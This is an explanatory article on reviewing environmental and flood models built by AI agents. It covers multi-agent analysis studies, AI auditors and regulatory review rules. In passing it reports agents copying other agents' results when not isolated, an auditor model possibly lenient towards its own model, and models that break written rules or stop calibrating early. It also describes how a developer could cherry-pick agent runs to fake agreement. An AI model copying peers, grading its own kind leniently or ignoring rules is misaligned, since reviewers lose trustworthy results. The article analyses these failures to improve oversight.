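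The models shared errors because the groups reasoned in similar ways. Water passes quickly through sand, so most groups concluded that the rain would soak in and hardly any would run off over the surface. In fact, surface runoff was a major part of the flow. The aerial photograph showed the gullies it had cut, but only one group accounted for them. Nearly all the groups also started their models with damp ground, as in a mature landscape, although the data showed that there was no groundwater yet. The ground gained water in the first year, but only one model reproduced this.

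The abstract's further claim that nine of the ten models overestimated evaporation is less certain, because nobody measured evaporation over the whole catchment. The researchers estimated it at 165 mm for the second year, which leaves 226 of the 565 mm of rain unaccounted for. If all the missing water evaporated, the true figure was 391 mm, and three of the models were within 20 mm of it.

*Impact of modellers' decisions on hydrological a priori predictions* (Holländer, Bormann and colleagues, 2014) reports that the modellers then met, compared their assumptions and walked over the site, where they saw deep gullies and a soil crust that kept water out. When they repeated their predictions from the same data, the predictions of flow and evaporation were closer together. For the third year, the groups that carried on had at first predicted between 67% and 291% of the measured flow. After the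 visit, they predicted between 111% and 271%, a narrower range in which every prediction was now too high.

The researchers nevertheless consider the second round the biggest step forward, because the models now included the crust and the dry start. However, the first round had the smallest daily errors for the third year. In a third round, the organisers offered more field data at pretend prices, and the groups spent between €1,160 and €32,540. Those who spent more did not improve more, although with seven groups this is weak evidence.

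The mean of all the models' daily flows was 24.2 cubic metres, close to the observed 21.8. But the models' average was too high on ordinary days, and on the days of highest flow it was only about two-fifths of the observed figure. Its error was therefore worst on the days that matter most for a levee.

### AI analysts with the same data

The nearest equivalent for agents comes from finance and social science, where researchers have given many agents the same dataset and question. In *When AI Analysts Disagree*, Gao and Xiao (2026) had 150 Claude Code agents test six hypotheses about how trading in a large US stock fund changed between 2015 and 2024. The agents worked in isolation because, in trial runs without isolation, some had found and copied other agents' results.

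AI agents were asked whether trading volume had grown. Those that counted dollars found that it rose 6.1% a year, while those that counted shares found that it fell 4.6%. Both measures are reasonable, and they gave different results because share prices rose over the period. The choice of measure explained 95% of the variation in the answers. Agents asked whether a river's floods have got worse could disagree in the same way if some looked at each year's highest flow and others counted days above a threshold.

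In an earlier study, 164 human teams tested similar hypotheses, which took about 27 person-years of work. The agents took 25 hours and cost $1,558. They used a narrower range of methods than the human teams. All 150 agents fitted a trend line by ordinary regression, and none worked with relative changes, as 58% of the human teams did. The agents' instructions asked for an average change per year, which may have steered them towards trend lines. Even so, their results were no closer together. The spread among the human teams was about as large as the statistical uncertainty of a single analysis. For four of the six hypotheses, the middle half of the agents' estimates spanned more than three times the uncertainty of a single analysis. This comparison is rough because the two studies used different data.

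Much of the variation came from the choice of language model. To measure how efficient the market was, all 50 agents running Claude Opus used one statistic, and 87% of the 100 running Claude Sonnet used another. Gao and Xiao also ran 35 Codex agents, which use OpenAI's models, and 34 of them measured volume by counting shares. The middle half of the volume estimates spanned 1.7 percentage points among the Codex agents and 10.7 among the Claude agents. Someone who used only Codex agents would have seen close agreement and probably thought the question was easy.

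Bertran, Fogliato and Wu (2026), in *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset*, ran a larger experiment, with nearly 5,000 runs across three datasets. The datasets covered red cards in football, the effect of AI help on programmers' speed, and television news and political views. The researchers used four language models and told every agent which quantity to estimate, but varied the rest of the instructions. Some agents received a neutral request, some were told that the hypothesis was plausible or implausible, and some were told to look for supporting evidence. The strongest version of that last instruction told agents to try many analyses.

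The agents still disagreed, on one dataset even about the direction of the effect. Human analysts disagree too. When 29 teams analysed the red-card data, 20 found significant bias against darker-skinned players and 9 did not. Telling agents that the hypothesis was plausible made only a modest difference. But the share of runs that supported the hypothesis differed by 34 to 66 percentage points, depending on the dataset, between agents told it was implausible and agents pushed hardest to find support. An AI auditor rejected a third of all runs as unsound, including more than half of those told to seek support. Excluding the rejected runs narrowed the gap but did not close it.

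None of these agents built an environmental model, so their percentages don't apply to river models. Calibration makes models of a basin agree on past river flow, so that agreement is almost no evidence that the models are right. Models that fit the gauge record equally well (equifinality) can still differ on what the gauge doesn't record, such as deep leakage.

The influence of the language model's habits probably does carry over, because it comes from the agent and not from the data. Schultze and colleagues got different river model structures from identical prompts. Using agents from different companies should lower $r$ but won't bring it to zero, since several companies' models arrived at nearly the same wrong mass in Frochte and Schmidt's study. Agents can also agree because they remember the same publication. In pilot runs, some of Bertran and colleagues' agents recalled published findings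 instead of analysing the data.

### Agreement that comes from copying

Gao and Xiao then let their agents revise their work, first after written reviews from other AI agents. Although 42% of the agents changed how they measured something, the spread stayed almost the same. After each agent then saw the five highest-rated reports, the spread fell by 80% to 99% among agents that ended up with the same kind of measure.

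Results on the volume question suggest that this was copying rather than learning. Of the agents that had counted dollars, 87% switched to shares, and of those that had counted shares, 68% switched to dollars. They had no analytical reason to swap. Copying raises $r$ in the formula, so the models agree more closely while their average gets no better.

The Chicken Creek modellers also converged after seeing one another's work, but they had gained new evidence about the catchment by walking over its gullies. When a group of agents converges, a reviewer can check the logs to see why they changed their models. A measurement or a demonstrated bug is a good reason for a change, while another agent's report is a poor one. The authority should also collect every agent's prediction before any of them sees another's.

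### Can one AI judge another's model?

An AI reviewer does best when it has something specific to check. Gao and Xiao later built a system in which one agent writes code to reanalyse a published paper and a separate agent compares the code with its specification and the data. Across ten papers, the reviewing agents found five faults serious enough to make the results untrustworthy and about 40 other major ones. In one case, the agent caught an invalid procedure labelled as a randomisation test, which would have produced plausible numbers, before a person reviewed the work. Nobody knows how many faults the agents missed.

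A reviewer that shares the builder's habits tends to miss the builder's mistakes, which is a reason to use another company's model, as the legoESM team did. In Bertran and colleagues' experiment, Claude Sonnet 4.5 was both the auditor and one of the four models audited. It rejected 18% of Sonnet's runs and between 26% and 48% of the other models' runs. Sonnet may have been the best analyst, but the experiment can't rule out that the auditor was lenient towards work like its own.

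AutoCred asks a language model for something much broader, a score for how credible a simulation is. Shrikant, Andelfinger and Cai (2026), in *LLM-Assisted Credibility Scoring for Simulation Models from Raw Time-Series*, built it around ChatGPT-5.1. The user supplies a written description of the simulation and the output of several runs. The language model lists the behaviour to expect, turns the list into weighted criteria, writes a program to plot the output, and scores each criterion from 0 to 1 using the plots. In one test, a simulated flock of birds scored 0.96 for flying in the same direction, 0.94 for keeping together, 0.93 for avoiding collisions and 0.95 for turning steadily. With the weights that the language model had chosen, the total was

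$$0.35(0.96) + 0.30(0.94) + 0.20(0.93) + 0.15(0.95) \approx 0.95$$

The final score is the average over all the runs.

Shrikant and colleagues compared AutoCred's judgements with human labels on 50 snapshots of simulated swarms, which people had marked as aligned, flocking or grouped. AutoCred scored between 0.15 and 0.27 on a measure where 0 is perfect and guessing gives about 0.69. This shows that it can recognise a flock in a picture, which is much easier than judging whether a simulation deserves trust. In one further trial it matched the labels poorly, scoring 0.61, and the researchers inspected the data and concluded that the human labels were wrong.

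The other tests used simulations that the researchers had deliberately spoiled. A model of wolves and sheep scored 94–95% with sensible settings and 9–11% when the wolves quickly died out. Flocks with broken rules scored 10–31%, compared with 94–96% for a normal one. Anyone could see these faults in a plot. The researchers did not compare the scores with experts' ratings of credibility or with field observations. AutoCred would probably have missed the motor that created energy, because its current and speed looked right.

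The score also depends on how the user describes the model. Shrikant and colleagues simulated share prices with a model that cannot reproduce a known feature of markets, which is that prices swing more after a fall than after an equally large rise. They then made that feature a requirement. The score was 84–87% when the user concealed the type of model, and 91–93% when the user disclosed that it could not produce the feature. The researchers regard this as correct, because AutoCred scored the simulation against its stated assumptions. But it is the wrong result if the score is meant to show whether a model is fit for its purpose. If the levee authority needs deep leakage in its model, a builder who leaves it out shouldn't earn a better score by disclosing the omission.

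Scores from seven repetitions of each test agreed to within about three percentage points. The repetitions again had a correlation close to 1, because the same language model read similar plots each time. A reviewer could use AutoCred to pick out obviously broken runs from thousands, but its 95% is not the probability that the model is right.

### Using agreement and spread in a review

If models for the levee pass all the other tests but still disagree widely, at least some of them must be wrong, and the real uncertainty is probably larger than the spread. The authority can also find out which choice makes the models disagree. To do this in Gao and Xiao's system, one agent lists the choices an analyst could make, another rejects the indefensible ones, and a program runs a grid of those that remain. In one of the ten published papers, the conclusion held in 58% of the analyses that used the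 paper's definition of the outcome and in 2% of those that used an alternative.

An agent could do the same for the basin by building eight models, with and without deep leakage, with gauge or satellite rain, and with two evaporation formulas. These would be more informative than a hundred models whose builders chose freely. Suppose the four with leakage predict peaks near 430 cubic metres per second and the four without it predict 520, whichever rain data and formula they use. The authority should then spend its money on groundwater measurements. But this method tests only the choices that somebody listed, and hardly any of the Chicken Creek groups would have listed a soil crust before they saw one.

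Close agreement is stronger evidence when the models differ more in their data, equations and builders. The authority can test how independent they are by having all of them predict floods in, say, thirty gauged basins whose records the builders never saw, and calculating the correlation between their errors. If the correlation is 0.6, a hundred models count as fewer than two independent ones. The correlation could be higher for predictions of 2100, because a change in climate that no model represents would push all the errors in the same direction.

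A developer can also manufacture agreement by choosing which models to submit. Suppose a developer who wants a low levee pays for 200 models, and the peaks they predict follow a bell curve with a mean of 500 and a standard deviation of 32. About 13 of the models will predict a peak below 452. The developer can submit ten of those, each with a sound method and a tidy report, and they will agree closely. At the roughly $10 per agent that Gao and Xiao paid, all 200 would cost about $2,000. Bertran and colleagues recommend that analysts publish their exact prompts and the range of results. The authority should also ask for the logs of every run, because agreement among ten models is much weaker evidence if the developer discarded 190 others.

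## How do agencies review models, and do their rules cover AI-built ones?

The levee authority's rules determine whether it could make the developer hand over the 190 discarded models. Agencies have reviewed environmental models for decades, often when nobody could check the predictions, such as forecasts of pollution from an unbuilt factory. Most of their rules and guidance date from before language models could write code. Much of it applies to any model, but very little concerns how the builder arrived at the model.

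### The EPA's general advice

The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) uses models to set pollution limits, plan clean-ups and decide on permits. Its *Guidance on the Development, Evaluation, and Application of Environmental Models* (2009) covers all of these uses, but its recommendations are not binding. The guidance was still on the agency's website in 2026, although EPA has moved its *Training Module on the Evaluation of Best Modeling Practices*, which teaches the guidance, to its web archive.

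EPA wants the effort of a review to match the stakes. The course ranks the uses of model results, with regulatory compliance, lawsuits and testimony to Congress at the top and basic research and bench-scale tests at the bottom. Using a model to make decisions about a levee would rank near the top. Ideally, decision-makers and modellers agree at the start how thorough the evaluation should be.

The team should write a quality assurance project plan before it builds anything. The plan describes the model and its intended use, its input and test data, how the team will judge its performance, and who is responsible for each check. It also lists events that would make the team overhaul the model or look for another one. EPA suggests questions to ask about the data, such as whether a data set has enough extreme values, which for a levee means enough large floods.

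In peer review, independent experts consider whether the model rests on sound science and whether it suits the decision. The agency can appoint a panel, use a standing body such as its Science Advisory Board, or hold a workshop. It gives the reviewers written questions. For example, it asked the reviewers of an economic model of climate policy whether the model's projections of energy use were reasonable given physical limits. Reviewers should also consider the model's application niche, the set of conditions in which its use is scientifically defensible.

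EPA calls the comparison of a model with reality "corroboration" rather than "validation", because "validation" suggests that the model is true. Corroboration can be qualitative, so where there are no measurements, experts can judge whether the model behaves as they expect the real system to. EPA's air-quality modellers also use dynamic evaluation, which checks whether a model correctly predicts how pollution responds to changes in emissions or weather. This test has the same aim as the differential split-sample test for river models, and passing it probably matters more for policy than a good match on an average day.

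Sensitivity analysis measures how much the output changes when an input or parameter changes. Uncertainty analysis estimates the range of possible outputs given what the modeller doesn't know. In the bucket model, 117 mm of water in a soil with a capacity of 100 mm produces 17 mm of runoff. Raising the capacity to 110 mm cuts the runoff to 7 mm, so the runoff is very sensitive to capacity. If the modeller knows only that the capacity is between 95 and 110 mm, the runoff could be anything from 7 to 22 mm.

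All of this advice makes sense for an AI-built model. But an agent could write every one of these documents in an hour, and it could write the quality assurance plan last, to suit the finished model. That plan would look the same on paper as one that people wrote in advance, but it wouldn't commit anyone to anything, as theirs would. The agency could easily solve this by asking for a copy of the plan before the work starts.

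### Reviewing a model from its first idea

EPA's guidance draws on a 2007 report by a committee of the National Research Council, which advised the US government on science. The report's chapter on model evaluation recommends evaluating a model throughout its life, from the choice of problem, through the conceptual model and the computer program, to each later use. A conceptual model describes, in words or a diagram, which processes matter, for example whether water leaks into deep rock.

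EPA and other organisations had traditionally started evaluating only once they had a program to test. Peer reviewers often accepted the conceptual model's assumptions and reviewed only what came after it. The committee cites limited evidence from groundwater modelling that new data overturned the conceptual model in 20–30% of analyses. The figure comes from Bredehoeft, one of the hydrologists who opposed the word "validation", and it may not hold in other fields. Testing the program more thoroughly would not have prevented those mistakes. An AI agent may settle the conceptual model in its first minutes of work, and a reviewer who begins with the finished program never examines that decision.

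The committee wanted models to give the right answer for the right reason. Its cautionary example came from the 1980s and early 1990s, when models' ozone estimates agreed well with measurements by any statistical method, but only because errors in the models cancelled out.

Hydrologists routinely calibrated their models' parameters, whereas air-quality modellers thought they should never do so. EPA, the state of California and others had paid for extensive research to measure emissions, reaction rates and similar quantities separately. Air-quality models still involved some adjustment, because they often took their weather from a simulation that modellers had nudged towards measurements. But an agent with few parameters to adjust can't improve its score much by adjusting them, which is an advantage when nobody is watching it work.

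The committee also reproduced EPA's list of checks on model code. An independent person or group should inspect the code, record every fault and later confirm that the author has fixed it. The team should test each module alone, then the connections between modules, and repeat all the tests after every change. People outside the project should try the program before its release and report anything odd. Crude checks, such as comparing a module's output with a calculation by hand or in a spreadsheet, are among the best, but they catch only gross faults. Even programs widely used for more than ten years had produced unstable solutions under some environmental conditions.

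The requirement for an independent inspector was easy to apply when the author was a person. If an AI agent wrote the code, the employee who gave it the task is arguably not the author, and could claim to be the inspector despite having an interest in the model's approval. A second agent that uses the same language model is hardly independent either. To preserve the rule's purpose, an agency would have to require the inspector to be independent of the company as well as of the code.

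The committee thought that modellers often make models more detailed than necessary. Every extra process adds parameters whose values the data may not determine, and makes the model harder for outsiders to follow. Some of the pressure to add detail comes from interested parties, who want their concerns represented even when this makes no difference to the result. With agents, adding a process takes almost no effort, and the agents that wrote legoESM sometimes added features nobody wanted. A reviewer could ask what a much simpler version would have predicted.

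### Air pollution, where the EPA names the model

For air pollution, EPA goes much further and tells applicants which model to use. A US company that wants to build a large factory or power station must first show that its emissions won't push the air over legal limits. Nobody can measure the effect of a plant that doesn't exist, and EPA's *Guideline on Air Quality Models* (2025) accepts that only modelling can determine it. The Clean Air Act requires EPA to specify the models for these permits, according to the agency's *2024 Appendix W Final Rule* (2024). EPA does so in Appendix W to Part 51 of Title 40 of the Code of Federal Regulations, which it can change only by publishing a proposal, taking public comments and issuing a final rule.

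The latest revision is EPA's *Guideline on Air Quality Models; Enhancements to the AERMOD Dispersion Modeling System* (2024). It lists an effective date of 28 January 2025, but EPA's *Support Center for Regulatory Atmospheric Modeling (SCRAM)* reports that it took effect on 21 March. It was still the reference in July 2026, when Tillerson's *Release of the regulatory AERMOD Modeling System* (2026) announced a new version of AERMOD, the preferred model for distances up to 50 km.

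AERMOD treats the emissions from a chimney as a plume that spreads in roughly a bell curve while the weather stays constant for an hour. EPA estimates that conditions such a model can't represent may make concentrations vary by up to 50% in either direction. The agency always looks for the most accurate model, but it also wants companies, states and the public to have a common basis for their estimates. If two companies both use AERMOD, their estimates are easier to compare because they share the model's errors.

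To become an EPA preferred model, a program must run on an ordinary computer and come with documentation of its mathematics, a test data set with inputs and results, and a thorough comparison with measurements or an established technique. Typical users, such as state agencies, must be able to run it from the documentation, and the code can't be proprietary. EPA also tests the model's performance and submits it to peer review. Once a model is preferred, an applicant who uses it with its official settings doesn't need to evaluate it again. A model loses its preferred status if it is changed in a way that alters the concentrations it predicts.

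An applicant who wants to use another model has three possible routes to approval:

| Route | What the applicant must show |
|---|---|
| Equivalence | The results that matter for the permit are within 2% of the preferred model's |
| Better performance | The alternative matches measured air quality better than the preferred model for this application |
| No preferred model exists | Peer review, a theoretical case that the model fits the problem, adequate data, no inappropriate bias and an agreed protocol |

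If AERMOD predicts 40 micrograms per cubic metre, the equivalence route requires a result between 39.2 and 40.8. On the last route, which bias counts as "inappropriate" depends on the model's purpose. A model for permits should not tend to underestimate, while a model for a state's plan to reduce ozone, which uses predictions only to compare scenarios, should not tend to overestimate.

An EPA regional office decides on each request, and the agency's Model Clearinghouse records its agreement in a memorandum. EPA lists four such memoranda from June to September 2024. Three covered variants of AERMOD, two of them for offshore projects, and the fourth covered a special approach for one aluminium smelter. Applicants seem to use this procedure mostly for small departures, so an entirely new model written by an agent would be an unusual request.

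None of these conditions depends on who or what wrote the code. A neural network trained to imitate AERMOD could in principle qualify as equivalent at one site, but that would not be evidence that it is equivalent at other sites. A model that needs a company's commercial language model for every run could not become a preferred model, because the code would be proprietary.

The rules are probably weakest on translation. A user may move AERMOD to a different computer platform without losing its preferred status if a test case shows that the concentrations haven't changed. One case was reasonable evidence when people made such changes by hand, but an agent could rewrite the whole program in another language in a few days. A test can also leave out a lot. The full comparison for Lahlou and colleagues' canopy model, for example, covered one orchard in May. A translated AERMOD could match a summer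 test case and contain a mistake that appears only over snow.

AERMOD has had mistakes too. The corrections in Tillerson's memorandum include two to AERMET, the program that prepares AERMOD's weather data. One version stored humidity as a whole number. Another part of the program marked missing cloud heights with −99999 instead of −9999, an error that can cause missing data to be treated as a measurement. Faults of this kind cause silent failures, and these were in a system that regulators have preferred since 2005. Many people use the same numbered version, so somebody eventually notices, and EPA publishes the correction. A model that an agent writes for a single permit may have only one user, so nobody else would run into its mistakes.

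EPA names no preferred model for ozone or for fine particles that form in the air. It states that no level of any performance measure indicates acceptable performance, and it prefers to compare a model with similar recent applications. This avoids the problems of a single NSE threshold but makes the standard depend on earlier models. If most of the recent applications came from AI agents that tend to make the same modeling choices, a new model could look normal while sharing their errors.

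### Britain, the European Union and Australia

The UK Treasury published the *Aqua Book* in 2015, after modelling mistakes had forced the government to cancel a railway franchise award in 2012. The book covers all government analysis and relies mainly on assigning roles to named people. One person commissions the analysis, another does it, and an "analytical assurer" who had no part in the work confirms that enough checking took place. When there are no observations to compare with, the analyst must still explain the uncertainty to the decision-maker, including any part that can't be quantified. These roles carry over fairly well to AI. An agent can do the analysis, but a person must still be answerable for each role.

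The European Food Safety Authority's 2014 opinion on good modelling practice covers models of how pesticides affect populations of plants and animals. Under it, modellers document each step from the regulatory question to the computer program, analyse sensitivity and uncertainty, and compare the results with measurements. Regulators can't observe a pesticide's effects in the countryside before approving it, so the models run on environmental scenarios, which are agreed descriptions of the conditions the assessment should cover, such as soil, weather and species. As with AERMOD, the results can be compared with each other even when nobody can check them.

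The *Australian Groundwater Modelling Guidelines* (2012), by Barnett, Townley and colleagues, deal most directly with missing observations. They sort models into three confidence classes, based on the data, the calibration and how far the prediction goes beyond both. Class 3 is the highest. Two of the indicators are simple ratios:

| | Class 3 | Class 2 | Class 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length of the prediction, compared with the record used for calibration | Under 3 times | 3 to 10 times | Over 10 times |
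| Pumping or other stress in the prediction, compared with the record | Under 2 times | 2 to 5 times | Over 5 times |

A poor result in one area is enough to put the whole model in the lowest class, however well it fits. Such a model can still help people understand an aquifer or assess a low-risk project. The exact cut-offs are conventions, and the ratios can't reveal a missing process. They are useful because a developer or an agent can improve them only by getting a longer record or making a more modest prediction, not by working harder on the model. The length ratio can be generous. A levee model calibrated on thirty years of flow and used to predict 2100 would be in Class 3 for length, because 74 years is only about 2.5 times the record, yet the climate may change a great deal in that time.

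### When the agency itself uses AI

US federal agencies must follow M-25-21, a 2025 memorandum on AI from the White House's Office of Management and Budget. Its central category is "high-impact" AI, according to *Groups Appeal EPA’s Refusal to Release Impact Assessments* (2026), a press release from the campaign group Public Employees for Environmental Responsibility (PEER). An AI tool is high-impact if its output is one of the main grounds for decisions that significantly affect people's rights, health or safety, in law or in practice. Before deploying such a tool, an agency must test it and complete an impact assessment. The memorandum also requires human oversight and monitoring after deployment.

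The public may not get to see the assessments. On 5 March 2026, PEER and the Free Information Group asked EPA for records about its use of AI in assessing chemicals, including screening tools used for seven chemicals. According to PEER, EPA found only its 2025 inventory of AI uses and its final impact assessments for high-impact tools. It withheld the impact assessments under the deliberative process privilege, an exemption that protects an agency's internal discussions before a decision. EPA reported no records in 13 other categories, which covered general rules on AI and its use. The groups announced an appeal on 15 September.

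This is one side's account. The privilege claim isn't absurd, since an assessment that the agency completes before deploying a tool does come before a decision. But EPA itself calls the documents final, and people outside the agency can't judge an assessment's quality without reading it. The absence of other records may mean that EPA has no written rules on these subjects, or that it searched narrowly. The dispute concerns chemicals, but an agency could use the same reasoning to withhold its assessment of an AI flood model.

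Courts provide another check, because under the Administrative Procedure Act they can overturn a rule that an agency didn't reach by reasoned decision-making. *AI Push in Rulemaking Adds New Legal Risks for Federal Agencies* (2026), the Society of Environmental Journalists' summary of a Bloomberg report, describes former federal officials' warnings that AI could expose rules to this kind of challenge. The concern is that people generally can't tell how current AI systems reach their conclusions. The uses the summary mentions are modest so far. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention uses AI to judge whether public comments support a proposed rule, and the Department of Transportation uses it to sort comments.

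That objection applies to some AI-built environmental models more than others. US courts have long accepted models, but in 1983 the federal appeals court in Washington held, in a case about lead in petrol, that an agency must explain a model's assumptions and methods and defend them if challenged. An agency that relied on an LSTM could explain the training data and test results, but not a chain of physical reasoning. If an AI agent wrote the model as a program, the agency could explain every equation, but it would still need its own reason for leaving out, say, deep leakage. Courts judge agencies on the reasons they gave when they decided, so a justification that an AI agent writes during the lawsuit would come too late.

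M-25-21 governs how federal agencies use AI, so it doesn't apply to private applicants or state regulators. If a company has an AI agent write a groundwater program and submits only the program, the regulator runs ordinary code and uses no AI. But if a federal official asked a language model to assess the application and largely followed its answer, the language model would probably count as high-impact AI under M-25-21.

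### The drug regulator's draft

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has thought harder about AI in the material that applicants submit. In January 2025 it published draft guidance on AI that produces information to support decisions about the safety, effectiveness or quality of drugs. As a draft it binds nobody, but it sets out a complete procedure in seven steps:

1. Define the question that the AI model will help to answer.
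2. Define its context of use, meaning exactly what it will do and what other evidence will accompany it.
3. Assess the risk.
4. Write a plan to establish that its output is credible in that context.
5. Carry out the plan.
6. Document the results and any departures from the plan.
7. Decide whether the model is adequate for the context.

Risk depends on the model's influence on the decision and the consequences of a wrong decision. One example in the draft is a drug with a life-threatening side effect, where a model is used to identify patients who can safely go home after a dose. If the decision is based on the model alone, its influence is high and the consequences of a wrong decision are serious. In another example, a model is used to check that vials contain the right volume, but the manufacturer also tests samples in the usual way, so the model has less influence.

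If the model turns out to be inadequate, the applicant can add other evidence, test more rigorously, put safeguards around its use, change the approach or give up on that use. Adding other evidence is the most useful option for environmental agencies, which usually can't improve the evidence for a model's predictions about the distant future but can rely less on those predictions. A levee authority could combine the model's prediction with the largest flood on record and leave room to raise the levee later.

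The FDA's approach fits AI-built models awkwardly in one respect, because the FDA had in mind AI that produces the result itself, such as an LSTM that outputs river flow. For such models, the applicant would describe the architecture, the training data and how independent the test data were. When an agent writes a conventional program, the program produces the result, and the applicant can't describe the training data of the commercial language model behind the agent because the applicant has never seen them. A regulator that copied the FDA's approach would have to decide whether to apply it to the program, the agent or both.

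### A permit application with an agent's groundwater model

Suppose a bottling company asks a US state for a permit to pump 5 million cubic metres of deep groundwater a year for fifty years. The basin is like the one that models A and B described. It covers 100 square kilometres, and of the 1,000 mm of rain that falls each year, 400 mm leaves by the river. An AI agent wrote the company's groundwater model, which predicts that the water level in a farm well 1 km away will drop by 8 m. The state allows a drop of up to 10 m. Records of groundwater levels cover only the last four years, when farms pumped half a million cubic metres a year.

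There appears to be no US rule specifically for groundwater models built by AI agents. A reviewer would have to rely on general advice, such as EPA's guidance or the five factors the agency published in 2003 for judging scientific information from outside parties: soundness, applicability, clarity, treatment of uncertainty and independent review.

Following that advice, the reviewer first asks for the plan, which should state the model's purpose, the data and the result that would count against the permit. Ideally, the company gave the state this plan before the agent began work.

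The conceptual model deserves the most time. In the agent's version, 150 mm of rain reaches the deep rock each year, as in model B. The company's pumping comes to 50 mm a year over the whole basin, which is a third of that. In model A, no rain reaches the deep rock, so unless pumping draws water down from above, all of it comes out of storage. If draining the rock releases water equal to 5% of its volume, the level falls by

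$$\frac{50\ \text{mm}}{0.05} = 1{,}000\ \text{mm}$$

or 1 m a year on average, and 50 m by the end. The river record fits both versions. The well records hardly help, because in model A the farms' pumping would have lowered the water by only 0.4 m in four years, which ordinary wet and dry spells could hide. The reviewer can do this calculation in a minute and should ask the company why it chose 150 mm. It's possible that nobody at the company chose it.

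The company must then show that the code works. Groundwater modellers have an exact solution for a single well in a uniform layer of rock, which Charles Theis published in 1935:

$$s = \frac{Q}{4\pi T}\,W(u), \qquad u = \frac{r^2 S}{4Tt}$$

Here $s$ is the fall in water level at distance $r$ from the well after time $t$, $Q$ is the pumping rate, $T$ describes how easily water moves through the layer, $S$ is the share of the layer's volume that it releases as water, and $W$ is a standard function that modellers look up. The company pumps about 13,700 cubic metres a day. With $T$ at 500 square metres per day and $S$ at 0.05, $u$ is 0.068 and $W(u)$ is 2.17, so the level 1 km away should fall by 4.7 m in the first year. If the program gives 2 m or 9 m for the same case, something is wrong with it. A result of 4.7 m doesn't support the 150 mm recharge figure, because the formula doesn't include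 recharge.

To assess the prediction itself, the reviewer gets a comparison with the four years of well levels. The prediction covers a period 12.5 times as long as that record, with pumping ten times as heavy, and either ratio is enough to put the model in the lowest Australian class. The company also submits an uncertainty analysis. If the agent varied the recharge from 120 to 180 mm, the predicted fall might range from 7 to 9 m, well within the limit. The reviewer should also ask for a run with no recharge, because varying the recharge around the agent's own assumption can't reveal that the assumption is wrong. A peer reviewer from outside the company would ideally check all of this, but the state may not pay for one.

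A company could provide everything in these steps and still leave out much of what a reviewer would want to know about an agent's work. No rule appears to require any of the following:

| What the company can keep to itself | Why the reviewer would want it |
|---|---|
| The prompts | They show whether anyone told the agent about the 10 m limit or asked for a small impact |
| Discarded models and runs | The 8 m could be a typical result or the lowest of 200 |
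| The language model, its version and its harness | Some are known to stop calibrating early or to break written rules |
| A log of the data the agent saw | Well levels that the company presents as a test may have guided the calibration |
| Who read the code, and which parts | Possibly nobody did |

These gaps existed before AI. A consultant who tried several conceptual models and submitted the most convenient one has never had to report the others. But trying a model used to take weeks of work, which limited how many a company could try and discard.

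Omitting the discarded runs matters much more than omitting the language model's version, because the reviewer can't discover those runs from the submitted model. The reviewer can run the delivered program without knowing which language model wrote it, so the version is mainly a hint about where to look for mistakes. Companies may object that their prompts are trade secrets, and the logs of 200 runs could be longer than anyone at a state agency has time to read. A reasonable compromise would be for the company to sign a statement of how many models it had the agent build and the range of their predictions, and to make the logs available if the reviewer has doubts. The state may not need a new rule for this, since permitting agencies can usually ask an applicant for more information.

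The company applying for a permit answers for errors because it signs the application. The federal programmes for hazardous waste, wastewater discharges and underground injection wells use a standard certification, though a state pumping permit may use a different one. The signer certifies, under penalty of law, that the information is true to the best of their knowledge and that qualified personnel gathered and evaluated it. An AI agent isn't personnel, so a company that submits a model nobody has read may have trouble signing honestly. However, the heaviest penalties are for knowing violations, and a manager who trusted a plausible but wrong model didn't know it was wrong. Many states also require a licensed geologist or engineer to seal such work, which gives the state a named professional to hold responsible. No rule seems to make the language model's supplier answer to the permitting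 agency.

The state takes responsibility too once it relies on the model, since it may have to defend its decision in court. But legal responsibility won't restore the water in the farmer's well. The state can protect the farmer better by attaching conditions to the permit, such as requiring the company to measure water levels every month and cut its pumping if they fall faster than predicted. The far edge of the basin would be the most useful place to measure. If the agent's model predicts a fall of only 1 m there over fifty years and model A is closer to the truth, measurements there would probably reveal the error within a decade.
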